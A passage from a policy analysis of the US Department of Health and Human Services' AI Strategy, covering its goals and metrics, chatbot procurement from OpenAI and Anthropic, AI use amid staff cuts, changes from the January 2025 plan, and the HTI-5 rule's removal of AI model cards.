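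## What the AI Strategy promises and how it differs from the January plan

HHS's AI Strategy covers much more than the safeguards for high-impact AI. In 20 pages, HHS set goals under five "pillars" and suggested ways to measure progress on each. None of the goals has a numerical target, a deadline or a budget.

### The five pillars

| Pillar | Main commitments | Suggested metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and public trust | Standard safeguards for high-impact AI; an inventory of use cases | Share of high-impact uses with finished assessments and independent reviews; time taken to respond to problems |
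| Infrastructure | Shared data, computing and models for all divisions | Datasets published for AI; models reused across divisions; cost savings |
| Workforce | Training for each type of job; approved AI tools; help desks and prompt libraries | Time saved per role; active users |
| Research | Reproducible methods; open models and datasets where lawful and safe | Share of funded projects that meet reproducibility thresholds; AI tools adopted in trials and care |
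| Care and public health | Priority health conditions; AI for clinical decisions, early warnings and outreach | Blood sugar control; hospital readmissions; deaths from sepsis and overdoses |

HHS called these "metric examples", so it did not commit to using them. Some would show very little, such as the share of high-impact uses with finished assessments, which can only be 0%, 50% or 100% because HHS lists only two such uses. Deaths from sepsis and overdoses matter far more, but they change for many reasons. HHS gave no starting figures and no method for estimating AI's contribution. The Washington Times (2025) also noted that HHS did not specify its efficiency goals.

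The most ambitious project is the "OneHHS AI-integrated Commons", part of the infrastructure pillar. Divisions have largely managed their own technology, which HHS says led to duplicated spending and too little sharing. The Commons would give them shared computing power, data, AI models and places to test new tools. For example, a CDC team could adapt a model that NIH had already built and tested. Divisions could still buy or build their own tools where their work required it. HHS did not say when the Commons would open or which office would run it.

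Under the workforce pillar's "try-first" approach, HHS encourages employees to use AI for routine paperwork and analysis, within the limits of privacy law, and to spend the time they save on work that needs human judgment. The approach does not loosen the safeguards for high-impact AI.

### Maturity stages and purchasing terms

HHS sorts its AI tools into four stages of maturity:

- **Latent, or pre-deployment:** The CAIO and technical leaders estimate the likely return on a tool that HHS is developing or buying.
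- **Emerging, or developing:** HHS leaders evaluate a pilot or a recently deployed tool. If it proves better than existing approaches, they try to change or retire those.
- **Realizing, or deployed:** The tool supports a division's regular work, and leaders keep evaluating it.
- **Leading:** HHS considers the tool the best of its kind and is spreading it across the department.

The first three stages mostly describe how close a tool is to regular use, so a tool can reach the third stage without proof that it works well. HHS is not known to have published the assessments it promised for 2025.

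HHS used firmer language about contracts. It banned training separate models without "explicit consent" but did not specify whether that consent must come from the department or from the people the data describes. It also promised to avoid dependence on a single vendor by choosing open and portable products. On auditing, it did no more than "strongly encourage" vendors to offer models that outsiders can examine.

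### The tools HHS introduced

HHS carried out the most visible part of the workforce pillar before it released the Strategy. It gave all employees access to ChatGPT in September 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare. The CDC already had a chatbot for all its staff, ChatCDC. Government Executive (2025) reported that it used OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

HHS added Anthropic's Claude in December 2025, after the company offered it to federal agencies for $1 a year. The FDA's Elsa also used Claude. But in early 2026, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let its AI be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Government Executive. The FDA then began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini.

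The order did not end HHS's use of Claude. On October 19, 2026, HHS announced plans to give Anthropic a noncompetitive contract to keep the department's existing Claude service running, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). It is unclear how HHS reconciled this with the order.

HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, told FedScoop that this was a questionable reason to skip competition for such general services. She also saw the notice as an apparent admission that HHS depends on Claude. Less than a year earlier, HHS had promised to avoid this kind of dependence. HHS describes the award as a temporary step before a competition that would choose several vendors.

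In June 2026, HHS took a more careful approach and sought vendors for short pilots with "power users", employees who need more than basic chat and summaries. Each pilot would give up to 1,000 people unlimited access to advanced models, with an option to expand to 10,000. HHS wanted to learn how these employees used the tools and what controls they needed, according to Nextgov's *HHS issues call for AI to support its ‘power users’* (2026).

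Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026) reported that HHS would compare several vendors before deciding on larger contracts. HHS also asked for a common unit of AI consumption so it could compare usage across vendors. Proposals were due on July 2, but no results are known.

HHS is also trying AI on more specialized work. Its 2025 inventory included a planned AI agent to help one division answer Freedom of Information Act requests. Robles (2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* that the department was testing AI on such requests by November 2026.

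### More AI and fewer staff

HHS made two forecasts for its 2025 inventory. In the compliance plan, it said its 271 use cases might "nearly double", or grow to more than 500. In the Strategy, it predicted growth of about 70%, to roughly 460. The actual figure was 447, so the Strategy's forecast was much closer. HHS probably wrote the two forecasts at different times.

These totals are a poor guide to how much HHS employees use AI. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that some of the growth may reflect new reporting requirements. A single tool can also account for several entries; ChatCDC had seven in 2024. Many entries are not yet in regular use, according to the policy center's figures for four large divisions.

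| Division | Pre-deployment | Pilot | Deployed | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 35 | 21 | 48 | 20 | 124 |
| CDC | 29 | 31 | 35 | 8 | 103 |
| CMS | 40 | 14 | 16 | 3 | 73 |
| FDA | 13 | 12 | 42 | 0 | 67 |

Fierce Healthcare printed these figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly counts, because NIH's add up to 124, its total number of use cases. If so, only 38% of the four divisions' entries were deployed. The FDA, which had the fastest growth, also had the highest share deployed, at 63%.

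NIH's AI use cases rose from 82 to 124 while its workforce fell by more than 4,000, to about 17,000, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). Nick Weber, an acting director in NIH's technology center, said the agency was adopting AI partly "out of necessity" and called it a "boon" for a smaller staff. He also said NIH sometimes had to slow down eager teams to make sure new tools had proper support.

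HHS's Office for Civil Rights was more explicit, listing "staffing shortages" in the inventory as the problem that its pilots of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were meant to solve. One pilot helps investigators understand legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings on Medicaid. Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the shortages were perhaps "of their own making". Venzke of the ACLU warned that AI could not replace all human decisions, especially during such rapid downsizing.

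The cuts were part of a wider effort to shrink the federal workforce, and most of the AI tools were not yet in regular use, so none of this shows that HHS cut jobs because AI could do them. But the cuts fit badly with the Strategy's stated aim to "train, retain, and empower existing employees at all levels". HHS laid off more people in May 2026, a month after Kennedy said it would hire 12,000.

HHS is not known to have published figures on time saved per role, which would help show whether AI has made up for lost staff. The closest evidence is from a CDC pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that produces research reports. An internal study found that 94% of prompts led to successful, high-quality reports, most within 30 minutes.

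### How the Strategy compares with the January plan

| Subject | January plan | AI Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 198 pages | 20 pages |
| Main audience | The whole health and human services sector | HHS itself |
| Goals | Innovation, trustworthy use, wider access, a skilled workforce | Governance, infrastructure, workforce, research, better care |
| Equity and bias | Recurring subjects | No use of "equity"; "bias" appears only inside "unbiased" |
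| Access | Includes people's access to care and services | Mostly access to data and AI tools |
| Risks | Discussed separately for each part of the sector | No separate discussion by sector |
| Action plans | About 67 pages across the five main chapters | Short lists of goals and current activities |
| Openness | Open-source tools and wider access to data | Open-source tools, open standards and open models where possible |
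| American technology | American leadership, but no buying preference among its goals | Preference for American-made products |

The discussion of bias changed most. HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that biased AI could misjudge people's needs, damage their health and raise costs, and it cited a 2019 study of racial bias in an algorithm used to manage patients' health. It also described ways AI could reduce inequality, such as instant translation for patients who face a language barrier. The Strategy kept civil rights protections for HHS contracts but no longer discussed how AI might treat some groups worse than others.

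HHS did not explain the change, though it fits Trump's orders against diversity programs. It was probably deliberate, because HHS seems to have consulted the January plan when writing the later documents. The January plan and the Strategy both describe divisions as having "many areas of complementary and interdependent responsibilities". The compliance plan repeats the January plan's line about tempered optimism and its prediction that AI's effects may come "faster and with greater impact than anticipated".

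Much of HHS's approach to its own AI also carried over. In both periods, the department relied on a governance board, a yearly inventory, staff training and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The January plan's "AI sandboxes" for testing new tools resemble the test environments in the Commons. Even "try-first" had a precedent, since HHS warned in January that overly strict internal rules could discourage useful experiments.

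HHS also kept its preference for openness, promising in the compliance plan that code written for the department would be "open by default." The principle has had little effect on the department's best-known AI tools, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all proprietary.

The January plan was broader than the Strategy, but its promises were not much firmer. HHS presented many of the plan's ideas as actions it "could pursue", and the plan's priorities for internal operations had no deadlines or budgets either. The Strategy lacks the January plan's detailed discussion of what HHS might do about AI in hospitals, insurance companies and state benefit programs.

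In its press release, HHS quoted three Republican members of Congress who supported the Strategy, including Representative Jay Obernolte, who praised a "thoughtful, outcomes-driven approach" to transparency and risk. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described the Strategy as promising annual public reports on AI uses and risk assessments, which is a generous reading because HHS promised to publish summaries only "as appropriate".

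Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that neither September document made clear whether HHS had prepared for such rapid growth in its use of AI.

HHS acknowledged in the press release that the Strategy was a "first step" and dealt mainly with internal operations, as OMB had directed. That is a fair defense of its narrow scope, but it means HHS's plans for the rest of the health sector have to come from elsewhere.

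### AI in clinical care

On December 19, 2025, two weeks after releasing the Strategy, HHS asked the public how it could help expand the use of AI in clinical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. Seeks Public Input to Expand AI’s Use in Health Care* (2025). Bennet reported in *HHS Vows to Prioritize Guidance, Coordination for AI Adoption in Clinical Care* (2026) that HHS received more than 7,000 comments.

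HHS responded at an online event on June 25, 2026, and later published the transcript as HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). Sharma, the deputy CAIO, said that besides better coordination and evaluation of tools, people wanted practical help with adopting AI. HHS then described what some of its divisions were doing:

- The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health is funding an AI agent for patients with heart failure. The agent should be able to make diagnoses and prescribe or change medication. The program also funds a second system to help people supervise it, and randomized trials in hospitals.
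- The Administration for Community Living is running a prize competition for AI tools that support caregivers.
- The FDA wants clearer rules that match a product's risks and cover its performance after it goes on sale. Its representative, Rick Abramson, gave few details because the agency was still developing the policy.

The event did not cover payment. Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, named payment as one of HHS's three main levers, along with regulation and research, but said the speakers would discuss only the other two. This gap is important because a hospital may not be able to afford a useful AI tool if Medicare and other insurers do not pay for it. The January plan had listed clearer decisions on coverage and payment among HHS's planned actions.

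In October 2026, ONC's HTI-5 rule removed two requirements for developers of certified health record software, according to Nonalgorithmic's critical essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Since January 2025, developers had had to give health care providers 31 pieces of information about predictive AI tools such as sepsis alerts. These "model cards" covered who built and funded a tool, what data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

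ONC proposed HTI-5 in December 2025. ONC later scaled back its plans for the certification program, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026), but still dropped the model cards. Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its scheduled publication.

ONC said in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that the changes would reduce burdens and support innovation. HHS expects the whole rule to save about $1.5 billion in compliance costs. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record companies, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards.

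In June, HHS said people in the health sector wanted help judging AI tools, but four months later it dropped the model cards, a source of information for doing so. Hospitals can still ask for these details in their contracts, but small clinics have less bargaining power than large hospital systems.

The decision also breaks more clearly with the January plan than anything in the Strategy does. In January 2025, HHS named the rule that created the model cards as one of two foundations for managing AI risks, alongside the NIST framework. HTI-5 changed what software companies must do, whereas the Strategy gave them no new duties.
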